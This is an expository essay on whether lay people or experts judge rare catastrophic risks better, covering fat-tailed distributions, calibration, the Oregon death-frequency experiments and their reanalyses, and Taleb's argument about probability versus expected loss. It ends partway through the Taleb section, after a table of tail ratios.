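# Whether lay people judge tail risks better than experts

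## What tail risk and calibration mean

Tail risk is the risk from rare, extreme outcomes, such as a flood that overtops every levee on a river or a war that kills millions. The term covers both how likely such outcomes are and how large they can get. Governments, insurers and households have to judge it, usually with little data. For half a century, psychologists have compared the judgements of lay people, who have no professional knowledge of a hazard, with official statistics and with the judgements of experts, who work on it.

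Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, grants that experiments of this general kind may replicate, but denies that they show that people overestimate tail risk. He argues that the experiments score estimates of an event's probability, while the harm people face also depends on the event's size, and that for some hazards probability is a poor guide to harm.

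### Two hazards with the same average

Much of this disagreement depends on which number a person is trying to estimate. In an invented example, hazard A kills 10 people every year, while hazard B has a 1% chance each year of killing 1,000 people and otherwise kills nobody. The expected loss, which is the sum of every possible loss weighted by its probability, is 10 deaths a year for both.

| Question | Hazard A | Hazard B |
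|---|---|---|
| How many people die in a typical year? | 10 | 0 |
| How many die in an average year, over the very long run? | 10 | 10 |
| How many die in the once-a-century year? | 10 | 1,000 |

So one person can call B harmless, another can call the two equal, and a third can call B a hundred times worse, without any of them being wrong about the facts. Even the last row needs care, because if each year's chance is independent of the others, about 37 centuries in every 100 will have no disaster from B and about 26 will have two or more. Perfect records from a century without a disaster would show no deaths from B.

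Small differences in wording decide which row applies. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked participants to imagine picking one person at random from the US population and say which of two causes was more likely to kill that person in the next year. For A and B, the right answer is that they are equally likely, because the person's chance of dying from each depends only on its average toll. But a participant who pictures an ordinary year will say A, and one who pictures the disaster will say B.

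### Thin and fat tails

Hazard B has disasters of only one size, but real hazards produce disasters of many sizes, and much depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Human height is the usual example of a quantity whose extremes are close to the typical value. Most adults are near 180 cm tall, and the tallest man on record, according to Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, was 272 cm, about one and a half times that. Wars vary far more in size. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) puts the median war between states since 1823 at 7,900 battle deaths and the Second World War at 16.6 million, more than 2,000 times as many.

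Height is thin-tailed, which means that even extreme heights barely exceed any high threshold they cross. War deaths are fat-tailed, which means that rare extremes can be far larger than all the other outcomes and make up most of the total. Taleb makes the distinction exact with a ratio, the average size of the outcomes above a high threshold K divided by K. As K rises, the ratio falls towards 1 for a thin-tailed quantity and settles at some value above 1 for a fat-tailed one. A fat-tailed hazard therefore has no typical size of catastrophe. However large a disaster people plan for, the disasters that exceed it will on average be much larger.

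Many fat-tailed quantities follow a power law, at least among their larger values:

P(X > K) ≈ L × K^(−α)

Here X is the size of the outcome, P(X > K) is the chance that it exceeds K, L is a constant and α is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a fatter tail. Raising the threshold tenfold makes it a hundred times less likely to be exceeded if α is 2, but only ten times less likely if α is 1. For wars between states with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset and colleagues report a fit equivalent to an exponent of 0.53. At that value, about three in ten wars that exceed any given threshold also exceed ten times that threshold.

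Clauset and colleagues report the exponent as 1.53, which differs only by convention. They describe the density, which is the relative frequency of outcomes at a given size, whereas the formula above describes the chance of exceeding that size. Newman shows that the density's exponent is always larger by one. His fit for the intensity of wars, measured as battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries fighting, is 1.80 for the density and so 0.80 here.

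If the exponent is 1 or less, the formula by itself gives an infinite average. Deaths in a real war can't exceed the number of people alive, so a true average exists, but its value depends on how the curve behaves near that limit, where there are no data. Even with a somewhat higher exponent, the average of past events is a poor estimate of the true average. Taleb's textbook *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives the example of the "80/20" distribution, named after the finding that a fifth of Italians owned four fifths of the land, in which about 92% of observations fall below the true average. Most short records of such a hazard will make it look milder than it is, and a few will make it look far worse.

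Not every skewed distribution is a power law. Newman gives the example of American forest fires, whose sizes span six orders of magnitude but whose frequency may drop sharply among the largest fires. He also regards some of the standard examples of power laws as unconfirmed. A claim that a hazard is fat-tailed can be wrong, because it concerns the most extreme events, for which there are the fewest observations.

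### Calibration, coverage and accuracy

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and outcomes. If a calibrated person gives each of 200 statements a probability of 10%, about 20 of them turn out to be true. If 60 are true, the person's probabilities were too low. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) stress in *Calibration of Probabilities*, the standard review of the early research, that the idea applies to a collection of judgements. One false statement given a probability of 70% does not discredit the person who made it, but 10,000 such statements of which only 25 prove true do. Disasters that strike once a century produce outcomes too slowly for this check, which is one reason forecasts of them are hard to score.

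People can also express uncertainty about a quantity as a range. Coverage is the share of these ranges that contain the true value, compared with the share they were expected to contain. Someone who gives fifty ranges and is 98% sure of each should miss once. The same review reports that 20 to 50% of true values fell outside such ranges, or 10 to 25 misses in fifty, so the ranges were much too narrow. Coverage doesn't measure the size of a miss, so a narrow miss counts the same as a miss by a factor of a thousand. A forecaster can also get excellent coverage by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

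Good calibration does not require much knowledge. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, examined ten real forecasts of rain from a period in which it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated without being able to tell a wet day from a dry one. The Brier score, which grew out of this paper, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, which doubles every score. On that scale, the constant 30% scores 0.42, and the actual forecaster scored 0.19. The forecaster did better by giving high probabilities on the wet occasions and low ones on the dry, an ability that meteorologists call resolution.

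Ranking hazards correctly is another separate skill. A person who estimates every death toll at fifty times its true value will still put the hazards in perfect order. When Lichtenstein and colleagues asked two groups of students to estimate yearly deaths directly, the groups' average answers correlated with the statistics at about 0.9 on logarithmic scales. The researchers declined to call this substantial accuracy. The true tolls differed by a factor of more than 800,000, and over so wide a range, anyone who knows that botulism kills fewer people than cancer will produce a high correlation. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, found that both insurance underwriters and university students ranked lethal events well but overestimated the chance of dying from them.

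### Three meanings of "better calibrated"

In the strict sense calibration concerns probabilities and nothing else. In the argument over tail risk the phrase "better calibrated" has a looser use, and a claim that one group is better calibrated than another may mean any of the following:

- Its probabilities are closer to the truth: it knows how often the event happens.
- Its expected losses are closer to the truth: it knows what the hazard costs on average, with frequency and size taken together.
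- Its idea of the distribution's shape is closer to the truth: it knows whether the extremes stay near the ordinary cases or run far beyond them.

Hazard B, which has a 1% yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, shows how errors in probability and expected loss can differ. Suppose one respondent believes there is a 5% yearly chance of a disaster that kills 100. That probability is five times too high, but the expected loss is 5 deaths a year, half the true figure of 10. Taleb describes this pattern when he writes that "one can overestimate the probability yet underestimate the expected payoff", and he gives a formal argument for it. Another respondent believes there is a 10% yearly chance of a disaster that kills 100. That probability is ten times too high, but the expected loss is correct. Because this respondent underestimates the size of the disaster, a hospital planner who relied on the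 answer would have beds for only a tenth of the casualties.

A person can judge the shape of a distribution correctly but get its level wrong. Someone who believes that every war killed half as many people as it did will also halve the average, and will underestimate the chance of passing any large threshold. But their beliefs still imply exactly the right tail exponent, because halving every value doesn't change the ratios between large and small wars. The opposite error is to know a hazard's average toll from the statistics but assume that each year will be close to it.

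A survey may find that lay people are worse than experts at estimating the probability of a disaster, the expected loss, or the shape of the tail, but a finding on one of these doesn't show how the two groups compare on the others. Which one matters depends on the decision. Someone betting on whether a disaster will happen needs only the probability. An insurer needs the expected loss to set a premium, and the shape of the tail to decide how much money to hold against a single terrible year.

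### Which experts, and which truth

Any such comparison also depends on who counts as an expert. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, repeat a warning that people may be called experts because of their role, whether or not anyone has checked their judgements. They draw on a framework in which experts should do well when the task resembles their daily work and that work gives them usable feedback. Weather forecasters, who are well calibrated, find out the next day whether it rained, while people who assess industrial accidents or terrorist attacks may wait years for an outcome. Thomson and colleagues chose military helicopter pilots partly because detailed accident reports make up for some of that delay. They found that experienced pilots' ratings of 13 kinds of incident followed the true frequencies more closely than trainees' ratings did. They measured this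 with a correlation, which reflects how well each group judged relative risk but cannot show whether either group had the probabilities right.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than lay people. Thomson and colleagues point out that most of the nine did not measure accuracy. One early study did, and its mixed group of 15 experts came closer than lay people to the annual death figures. But it had asked for ratings of "risk". *Rating the Risks*, a study of thirty activities and technologies, found that experts' risk ratings followed yearly deaths so closely that they seemed to treat the two as the same thing, while lay ratings followed them only moderately. If such ratings are scored against yearly deaths, experts gain an advantage just from interpreting "risk"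 as the scorer does. When Wright and colleagues removed that advantage by asking for frequencies directly, underwriters were only slightly more accurate than students.

The "true" frequencies used to score people's answers should be questioned as much as the choice of experts. Lichtenstein and colleagues note in a footnote that theirs were statistical estimates, taken from reports for 1968 to 1973. A six-year record of hazard B would contain no deaths 94% of the time, and a respondent who gave the correct average of 10 deaths a year would then appear to be imagining a danger. If a single disaster fell within the six years, the record would average 167 deaths a year, and the same answer would look far too low. Lichtenstein and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by leaving out causes of death that fluctuated strongly from year to year. Their figures are more trustworthy for the causes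 they kept, but their study provides the least evidence about the hazards over which the two sides disagree most. It did include floods and tornadoes, both of which Taleb counts as fat-tailed.

Some hazards have no record to consult. *Rating the Risks* could use counts of known victims for handguns and commercial aviation, but for nuclear power it had to rely on calculations about processes that nobody fully understood. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that a committee reviewing the main American reactor study of the time was certain the study's margins of error were too small but could not say by how much. Such a figure is an expert opinion, so a lay estimate that differs from it is not necessarily the one that is wrong.

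## The evidence that people misjudge how often rare dangers kill

The belief that ordinary people exaggerate rare dangers goes back largely to five experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues ran in Eugene, Oregon, in the 1970s. They chose 41 causes of death to cover the range of yearly death tolls in American statistics. The rarest were smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, and vitamin poisoning, which killed about one person a year. The most common were heart disease, with 738,000 deaths a year, and all diseases combined, with 1.7 million.

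### Comparing two causes at a time

In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters compared 106 pairs of causes of death. The League is a civic organisation, and the researchers considered its members among the best-informed people in town. For each pair, participants chose the more likely cause and estimated how many times more likely it was. The true ratios ranged from 1.25 to about 100,000.

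Most people chose correctly once one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other. Students averaged 71% correct and League members 77%. But they made large errors on some pairs. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of students and 23% of League members chose it. The students' average answer was that accidents killed 25 times as many people as stroke. Nearly two thirds of the students thought botulism killed more people than lightning, but lightning killed 52 times as many. Students also exaggerated some real differences. Motor vehicle accidents killed 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, and the students' average answer was 356 times.

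These averages are geometric means, which average the logarithms of the answers to keep a few enormous guesses from having too much influence. The average judged ratio rose with the true ratio, but too slowly. When the true ratio rose tenfold, the students' answers rose less than fourfold and the League's about fivefold. People gave very different answers for pairs with the same true ratio, and the two groups erred on the same pairs.

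People were also consistent in their errors. Someone who ranked accidents above stroke and stroke above emphysema nearly always ranked accidents above emphysema too. The median participant was consistent on 17 of the 18 sets of three causes that allowed this check. But individual answers were far less accurate than the averages. The median student's ratios were off by a factor of 22.5, and the median League member's by 17.6.

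### Estimating the deaths directly

People can get a ratio wrong by misjudging either cause in the pair, so Lichtenstein and colleagues next asked 74 other students, and no League members, to estimate the yearly deaths from each cause. As a starting point, they gave 40 of the students the correct figure for motor vehicle accidents, 50,000 deaths a year, and gave the other 34 the correct figure for electrocution, 1,000. They dropped four students whose answers were wildly high or low. The table gives the groups' average answers for nine of the causes.

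| Cause | Statistical deaths per year | Average estimate, given 50,000 road deaths | Average estimate, given 1,000 electrocutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 | 43,772 |
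| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The primary bias is to overestimate small death tolls and underestimate large ones. In the group that started from road deaths, the best-fitting curve gives an estimate of about 190 deaths a year for a cause that kills one person, and about 15,000 for a cause that kills 100,000. The actual toll grows 100,000-fold between those points, but the estimate grows only about 80-fold. The curve matches the actual toll at about 800 deaths a year.

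The secondary bias is the tendency to overestimate or underestimate particular causes relative to others of equal frequency. The researchers measured it from the curve rather than from the true death toll, which later summaries often omit. Homicide counts as overestimated in their analysis, although both groups put it at less than half its real toll, because the curve predicted an even lower estimate. The same is true of cancer. Estimates for floods and tornadoes were too high by both standards, averaging three to four times the true toll for floods and five to eight times for tornadoes. The two groups' departures from their own curves correlated at 0.91, so these errors were tied to the causes of death rather than to a few unusual respondents.

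### Ease of recall as the explanation

Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed much of this to the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described in 1973. People using this mental shortcut judge how often something happens by how easily examples come to mind. If they can recall about as many deaths from a rare cause as from a common one, their estimates will be too close together (the primary bias). If they remember a tornado more easily than an asthma attack, they will overestimate how often tornadoes kill (the secondary bias). For the primary bias, the researchers also considered anchoring, in which people start from a convenient number and adjust it too little.

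To measure what people might be remembering, the researchers went through 184 days of the local newspaper. It reported no deaths from diabetes, breast cancer or tuberculosis, while tornadoes were the eighth most reported cause on the list. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the paper reported 9.6 times as many homicide deaths. Causes that the paper reported often and causes that kill several people at once both tended to lie above the curve.

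When other students compared the frequencies of English words and of occupations, they did better than students had with deaths, and for words the flattening disappeared. So people's reluctance to write large numbers cannot explain the flattening with deaths. The last experiment tried to remove the secondary bias. The researchers showed students 19 badly misjudged pairs with the earlier group's answers, warned some of the students about publicity and vivid memories, and asked for better answers. About 54% of the new answers came closer to the truth with the warning, and 52% without it. The students may have been unable to stop relying on vivid examples when asked, or they may not have known the numbers.

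### What the participants never had to judge

Every question was about deaths nationwide in an ordinary year. Nobody estimated how many people would die in the worst flood year in a century, or the chance of a year ten times worse than usual. The closest task was a side exercise in which 13 employees of a research institute estimated how many people die in a single fatal episode of each cause. Their average for floods was between five and six. The researchers used these figures to rank causes by how catastrophic they seemed, and did not check them against real floods. So the results concern probability, as Taleb objects, and do not test how well people judge extreme losses.

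The experiments also had no expert group. League members were well informed, but they weren't chosen for knowledge of epidemiology or accidents, so the data can't show that lay people judge worse than specialists. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the same biases might operate, perhaps more strongly, for hazards that lack adequate statistics, such as recombinant DNA research and nuclear waste, but they had not studied those hazards.

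### Regression to the mean

A flattened line can also come from people whose memories are imprecise but unbiased. Suppose the typical cause on a list kills 1,000 people a year. For a cause that kills 10, one person remembers 1 death and another remembers 100, so the geometric mean of their memories is 10, the correct number. If both reported what they remembered, the average line would not flatten.

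But neither of them should trust so poor a memory completely. A person who remembers a very low number has probably met a rare cause and also happened to remember too few deaths from it. The best guess therefore lies somewhere between the memory and the typical toll. If true tolls and memory errors both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the best guess is

log(guess) = w × log(memory) + (1 − w) × log(typical toll)

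where w is the variance of the true tolls divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the memory errors. When the two variances are equal, w is one half, and the guess falls midway between the memory and 1,000 on the logarithmic scale.

| True deaths | What two people remember | Their best guesses | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 and 100 | 32 and 316 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 and 10,000 | 316 and 3,162 | 1,000 |
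| 100,000 | 10,000 and 1,000,000 | 3,162 and 31,623 | 10,000 |

Estimates are ten times too high for the rare cause and ten times too low for the common one, even though nobody's memory favours vivid deaths and everybody makes the best use of what they know. As memory gets worse, w falls and the line gets flatter. This fits the Oregon results, where the line was steepest for words, which people encounter constantly, flatter for occupations and flattest for causes of death.

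The apparent bias also depends on whether one groups causes of death by their true toll or by people's guesses. In the example, causes that kill 10 people get an average guess of 100, but the causes that people put at 100 also have an average true toll of 100. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, likewise showed that the same probability judgements can look underconfident when sorted by the true probability and overconfident when sorted by the stated one, and that random error is enough to produce both patterns.

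Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tested regression against availability. They repeated the Oregon tasks with German students and German statistics, and found much the same accuracy (71% correct on the pairs) and a similarly flattened line. They then used each explanation to make numerical predictions. For regression, they moved the true death rates 10% of the way towards the average. For availability, they tried two versions, one based on the number of deaths people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances, and the other on how often newspapers mentioned each cause. They also added two sets of questions, on types of cancer and on infectious diseases.

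Regression and personal recall were each best in 5 of 14 comparisons and tied in one, while the version based on exposure and familiarity was best in 3. When the researchers looked at each person's choices separately, recall best fitted 22 of the 31 people they could classify on cancers, and regression best fitted 17 of 26 on infections. The two explanations are hard to separate because the number of deaths people recalled from their own circles followed the true frequencies fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.77 for the Oregon causes. This weakens the original account of the primary bias, which depended on recall being largely independent of frequency.

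Regression can't explain why two separate groups of students made nearly the same errors about the same causes of death, because random errors cancel when averaged over many people. The flattening may be a by-product of poor memory, but the secondary bias in the Oregon data must have some further source that the students shared.

### Whose deaths people had in mind

Age is one possible explanation. Few 20-year-olds know anyone their own age who has died of a stroke, while many know of someone killed on the road. Benjamin and Dougan (1997) proposed that people attend mainly to risks in their own age group, which is sensible when deciding what to avoid. According to Hertwig and colleagues, Benjamin and Dougan showed that the original Oregon data reflected this sensitivity. Lichtenstein and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in their students, who underestimated deaths from stroke, stomach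 cancer and diabetes and overestimated deaths from road accidents and pregnancy.

In a follow-up, Benjamin, Dougan and Buschena (2001) collected new estimates from 98 people. According to Hakes and Viscusi (2004), in *Dead Reckoning*, they could not reject the hypothesis that people judge large risks without bias. But failing to detect a bias in so small a sample is weak evidence that none exists.

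Hakes and Viscusi surveyed adults in Phoenix, Arizona, in 1998, and used answers from 462 of them, whose average age was 44, on 23 causes of death. The flattened line should have been much weaker in this sample if it came from the narrow experience of students, but it was still there. People overestimated causes that killed fewer than about 1,500 people a year and underestimated those that killed more, although the crossing point was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 710 to 4,320. At the average level of risk, a 1% difference in actual deaths between two causes went with only about a 0.5% difference in the estimates.

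Estimates responded more strongly to real differences between causes as respondents got older, up to somewhere between 50 and 60, which fits learning from experience. Education mattered more than age. College graduates estimated 82,571 deaths from heart disease on average and everyone else estimated 27,768, both far below the actual 720,000. Hakes and Viscusi's data did not support a related prediction, that men's and women's estimates would each follow the death rates of their own sex.

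The Oregon instructions said explicitly that the question was about deaths in the whole country, not the participant's own risk. Age may explain some of the errors, but a student who answered with the risks students face still gave a wrong answer, even if it was perhaps useful in her own life.

### Anchors, response formats and averages

The size of the primary bias depends heavily on how the researcher asks, and there is no fixed frequency below which people overestimate a danger. Students who started from 50,000 road deaths gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes than students who started from 1,000 electrocutions. The first group switched from overestimating to underestimating at about 800 deaths a year, and the second at about 250. The German students, who were told only that about 850,000 people die in Germany a year, gave a median of 15 for measles, which killed 2, and 10 for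 lightning, which killed 7. Their errors on rare causes were far smaller than those of the Oregon students, who had put measles at 331 or 85 deaths, depending on their starting number, when it had killed 5.

Armantier (2006) designed an experiment to study both anchoring and age. According to Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, groups of 35 people estimated deaths in the whole American population, in their own age group or in a different one, and some did one task after another so that their earlier answers could act as anchors for later ones. The same anchoring could occur whenever people estimate deaths for a long list of causes.

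Changing the form of the question can have an even larger effect. Around the time of the Oregon work, psychologists asked 158 people to estimate what share of those with each of twenty conditions die of it in a year, using four mathematically equivalent forms of the question. The statistical rate for diabetes was 800 deaths per 100,000 people with the condition. People who estimated that rate directly gave an average of 487. Those who were told how many people had diabetes and estimated how many died gave answers equivalent to 101. Those who estimated how many people survive for each one who dies gave the equivalent of 52, and those who were told the number of deaths and estimated the number of survivors gave the equivalent of 5,666. The estimates therefore ranged from about one-fifteenth of the statistical rate to about seven times that rate, depending on the wording. However, the ranking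 of the twenty conditions was much the same in all four versions.

People also overestimate deaths from the rarest causes partly because nobody can answer with fewer than zero. For a disease that kills two people a year, there is far more room to guess too high than too low. Hertwig and colleagues credit Benjamin, Dougan and Buschena with this point and add that it may explain why their student participants made the largest proportional errors on infections, many of which almost never occur in Germany.

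Whether people appear to underestimate common causes of death depends on which average is used. In the Phoenix survey, the geometric mean for diabetes was 4,846 deaths, a tenth of the true toll, while the arithmetic mean was 48,004, almost exactly right. None of the arithmetic means fell below the true toll, because a few people gave huge answers that pulled them up. The typical respondent did underestimate common killers, so the geometric mean better describes what most people believe. But the claim that people underestimate diabetes deaths applies only to typical respondents, not to the group's combined answers. For rare causes, using the arithmetic mean makes the overestimate larger. The arithmetic mean for botulism was 13,754 deaths, compared with a geometric mean of 623 and a true toll of 2.

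### Dramatic deaths and the news

The best-known lesson of the Oregon experiments is that people overestimate dramatic deaths because the news is full of them. Pachur noticed that no one had tested this statistically. Lichtenstein and colleagues had only observed that the causes above their curve seemed sensational and the ones below it undramatic. Pachur searched for later studies that used at least half of the original causes and measured both judgements and media coverage. He found two, the German one and a Swiss one from 2012, and he had worked on both.

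He classed 22 of the causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, based on remarks in the original papers, and had 250 people rate how dramatic each cause was. Then he ranked the causes in each data set by actual deaths, by estimated deaths and by media coverage, and compared the ranks. If floods rank 13th from the bottom by actual deaths but 20th from the bottom by estimated deaths, people overestimate them relative to other causes.

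In the three data sets combined, dramatic causes ranked higher in media coverage than undramatic ones of the same actual frequency, as expected, by about ten places in a list of 41. In people's judgements they ranked only about one place higher. Pachur reported the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a model with an effect than a model without one. For the original Oregon judgements the factor was 8, moderate evidence that people placed dramatic causes too high. For the German and Swiss judgements it was about 0.2 each, moderate evidence that they did not. The three sets together gave 0.14, or about seven to one against the effect.

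The classification could have made the Oregon result look stronger than it was. It drew partly on a passage in which the original researchers listed the most overestimated causes of death and called them sensational, so some causes counted as dramatic because Oregon students had overestimated them. The Oregon effect remained under the independent ratings, which avoid this problem, with a Bayes factor of 6.

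The evidence against a drama effect is weaker when more data are included. Pachur also analysed eight data sets that had judgements but no media measures, including those of Benjamin and colleagues, Armantier, and Hakes and Viscusi. None of the eight gave good evidence for the effect on its own. But across all eleven sets the Bayes factors were 0.40 and 0.67, which he calls inconclusive, and the ratings of drama had a small positive effect whose interval excluded zero. The title of the university's press release, *People don't overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (2024), is stronger than those figures justify. The data are hard to reconcile with a large and general bias towards dramatic deaths, but not with a small one.

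Comparing ranks can also miss errors. If everyone tripled their estimates for tornadoes and floods, and neither passed another cause in the list, the ranking would show no error. For the same reason, Pachur's analysis is not evidence for or against the primary bias, which can severely compress the range of estimates without changing their order.

The combined data support a different version of the availability explanation. Once the true ranking was taken into account, deaths among people's own family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates, with a Bayes factor of about 120, but media coverage did not. People do seem to judge by the examples they can recall, mostly from their own lives. Deaths in their personal circles also matched the true ranking slightly better than news coverage did.

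### When an artefact is still an error

How much of the original findings survives depends partly on whether flattening from poor memory should count as a mistake. In the related debate on confidence, a critique of Erev and colleagues, *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000), addressed the same question. For someone who has to act, the useful test runs in reverse, from the estimate to the likely true toll, because an official who hears an estimate doesn't know the true toll.

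For the paired comparisons, the slope of this reverse line can be calculated from the published figures as the squared correlation divided by the original slope, which gives about 0.8 for both the students and the League. When the average judged ratio rose tenfold, the true ratio rose between six- and sevenfold. Read this way, the groups' answers no longer look flattened and are slightly too far apart. A single student was a much worse guide. With a typical individual correlation of 0.45, a tenfold rise in one student's ratios went with roughly a twofold rise in the true ratio, so people who made the best use of poor memories would have given far more cautious answers.

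In the direct estimates, the students who started from 50,000 road deaths put nine causes at between 100 and 500 deaths a year. All nine killed fewer people than these students estimated, and their true tolls averaged 16. The students who started from 1,000 electrocutions also put nine causes in that range, but seven of these killed more people than estimated, and the true average was about 410. Whether an estimate of 300 deaths was too high or too low therefore depended on the starting figure the experimenter supplied. Both groups erred in the same direction only on the rarest causes. Their estimates were several times too high for causes that killed fewer than twenty people a year in a country of 205 million. Regression to the mean doesn't explain this error, which remains when one sorts the causes by estimate.

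The evidence that people fail to recognise some common killers is stronger. Typical estimates of diabetes deaths were 18 and 38 times too low in the two Oregon groups, 10 times too low in Phoenix and 55 times too low in Germany. Both Oregon groups thought that fires killed about two or three times as many people as diabetes, when diabetes killed five times as many as fires. Pulling every estimate equally towards a common middle would narrow the gap between the two causes but couldn't reverse their order, so these students must have known less about diabetes than about fires. The later groups got the order right but still thought that diabetes killed no more than twice as many people as fires. The true ratio was 11 in the American statistics and 41 in the German ones. A health department that divided its budget by these estimates would spend far too little on diabetes, whether the errors came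 from the news, the respondents' age or ordinary forgetting.

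## The argument that apparent overestimation is correct for fat-tailed risks

Taleb objects to using past death tolls to compare diabetes with rare disasters. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, he discusses the advice that Americans should worry about diabetes rather than Ebola, which killed only two of them in 2016. He replies that if a newspaper reported the sudden deaths of two billion people, Ebola would be a far likelier cause than diabetes. Ebola is contagious, so a year with two deaths is a poor guide to how bad a later year could be, whereas the toll from diabetes, which doesn't spread between people, will be close to the previous year's.

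### What Taleb claims about the public

Taleb makes his boldest claim for ordinary people in the caption to a chart comparing what Americans die from, what they search for on Google and what the media report. He says the mismatch shows "the rationality of common people with a good tail risk detector", in contrast to the ignorance of "experts" (his quotation marks), and that people are "more calibrated to consequences and properties of distributions than psychologists claim". He argues that young and middle-aged adults have little reason to think about heart disease but good reason to think about epidemics and terrorism. He also argues that terrorism kills few people because it gets so much attention. If so, the statistics measure the danger that remains after people have taken precautions, and someone who rates the danger higher may be thinking of what would happen without those precautions.

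The chart is poor evidence on whether lay people judge tail risks better than experts. It contains no expert estimates, and Google searches reflect curiosity about a danger, not how likely or how large people think it is. In the same discussion, Taleb writes that we worry too much about diabetes and too little about Ebola, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the public detects tail risks well.

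Taleb has also seemed to hold the opposite view, that the public underestimates rare catastrophes. Insurance Journal (2016) read his book *The Black Swan* (2007) that way, and noted that he had started one hedge fund and advised another on that thesis. The two positions could both be right if people overestimate how often disasters happen but underestimate how bad they get. But then people would be wrong about both frequency and severity, and would get the expected loss right only if the two errors happened to cancel.

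Taleb's more cautious claim is that many of the psychologists' results are spurious because they measured beliefs about probability and drew conclusions about risk. This could be true even if the public judged tail risks very badly. He can defend it with mathematics alone, by showing that probability and expected loss can differ greatly.

In a table of true and false biases in *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, Taleb accepts that people overestimate small probabilities in laboratory bets with limited prizes and favour long shots in lotteries. He objects when researchers extend these results to hazards with no clear upper limit. The best-known laboratory bets come from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on prospect theory (1979), in which the experimenters told participants the odds. Someone who knows the odds can't misestimate them, so these experiments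 measure decision weight, the influence an outcome has on a choice. They don't show whether people estimate the probabilities of floods or epidemics correctly.

### Why a correct forecast can lose money

Taleb's argument comes from his former business, options trading. He retells a story from one of his earlier books, in which a manager asks a trader whether the market will go up or down. The trader confidently answers "up", and the manager is furious to find that the trader has bet on a fall. But the answer and the bet are consistent. Suppose the market has a 90% chance of rising by 1% and a 10% chance of falling by 20%. It will probably rise, but the average change is a loss of 1.1%, so betting on a fall is better.

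Traders distinguish a binary contract, which pays a fixed sum if a price passes some level, from an ordinary option, which pays more the further the price moves past that level. Taleb argues that the dangers people face are nearly always like the ordinary option, because an earthquake or a market crash has no standard size. He compares a binary contract on "collapse" to a health insurance policy that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness.

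His example of a costly confusion between the two is the bank Morgan Stanley. In 2007 it correctly expected American house prices to fall, but it lost $10 billion because it had arranged its position to gain from a mild fall and lose from a severe one.

### The expected loss above a threshold

To measure the gap, Taleb compares two ways of calculating the losses from disasters above some threshold K. The correct way takes every disaster at its actual size and weights it by its probability:

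I₁ = ∫ x f(x) dx, from K to infinity

Here x is the size of the disaster and f(x) is its density. The shortcut treats every disaster above the threshold as if it were exactly at the threshold:

I₂ = K × P(X > K)

The shortcut is exact for a binary contract but gives too low a value for anything that can exceed K by a varying amount. The ratio I₁/I₂ equals the average size of the outcomes above K divided by K, which is the same ratio Taleb uses to tell thin tails from fat ones.

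For a power law, P(X > x) = L × x^(−α), and differentiating gives the density f(x) = αL × x^(−α−1). So

I₁ = αL × ∫ x^(−α) dx = αL × K^(1−α) / (α − 1)

I₂ = K × L × K^(−α) = L × K^(1−α)

I₁ / I₂ = α / (α − 1)

The threshold and the constant L cancel, so the ratio depends only on the exponent α. The result holds only for α above 1, because otherwise I₁ is infinite. As α falls towards 1, the ratio grows without limit.

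For a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), the ratio tends to 1. A Gaussian quantity exceeds its mean by more than 3.09 standard deviations once in 1,000 times, and then by only about 3.36 on average. The table gives Taleb's ratios for the Gaussian and for an exponent of 1.1, along with figures for the "80/20" distribution (α = 1.16) calculated from the formula.

| Chance of exceeding the threshold | Gaussian | "80/20" power law, α = 1.16 | Power law, α = 1.1 |
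|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.36 | 7.25 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.14 | 7.25 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.08 | 7.25 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.06 | 7.25 | 11 |

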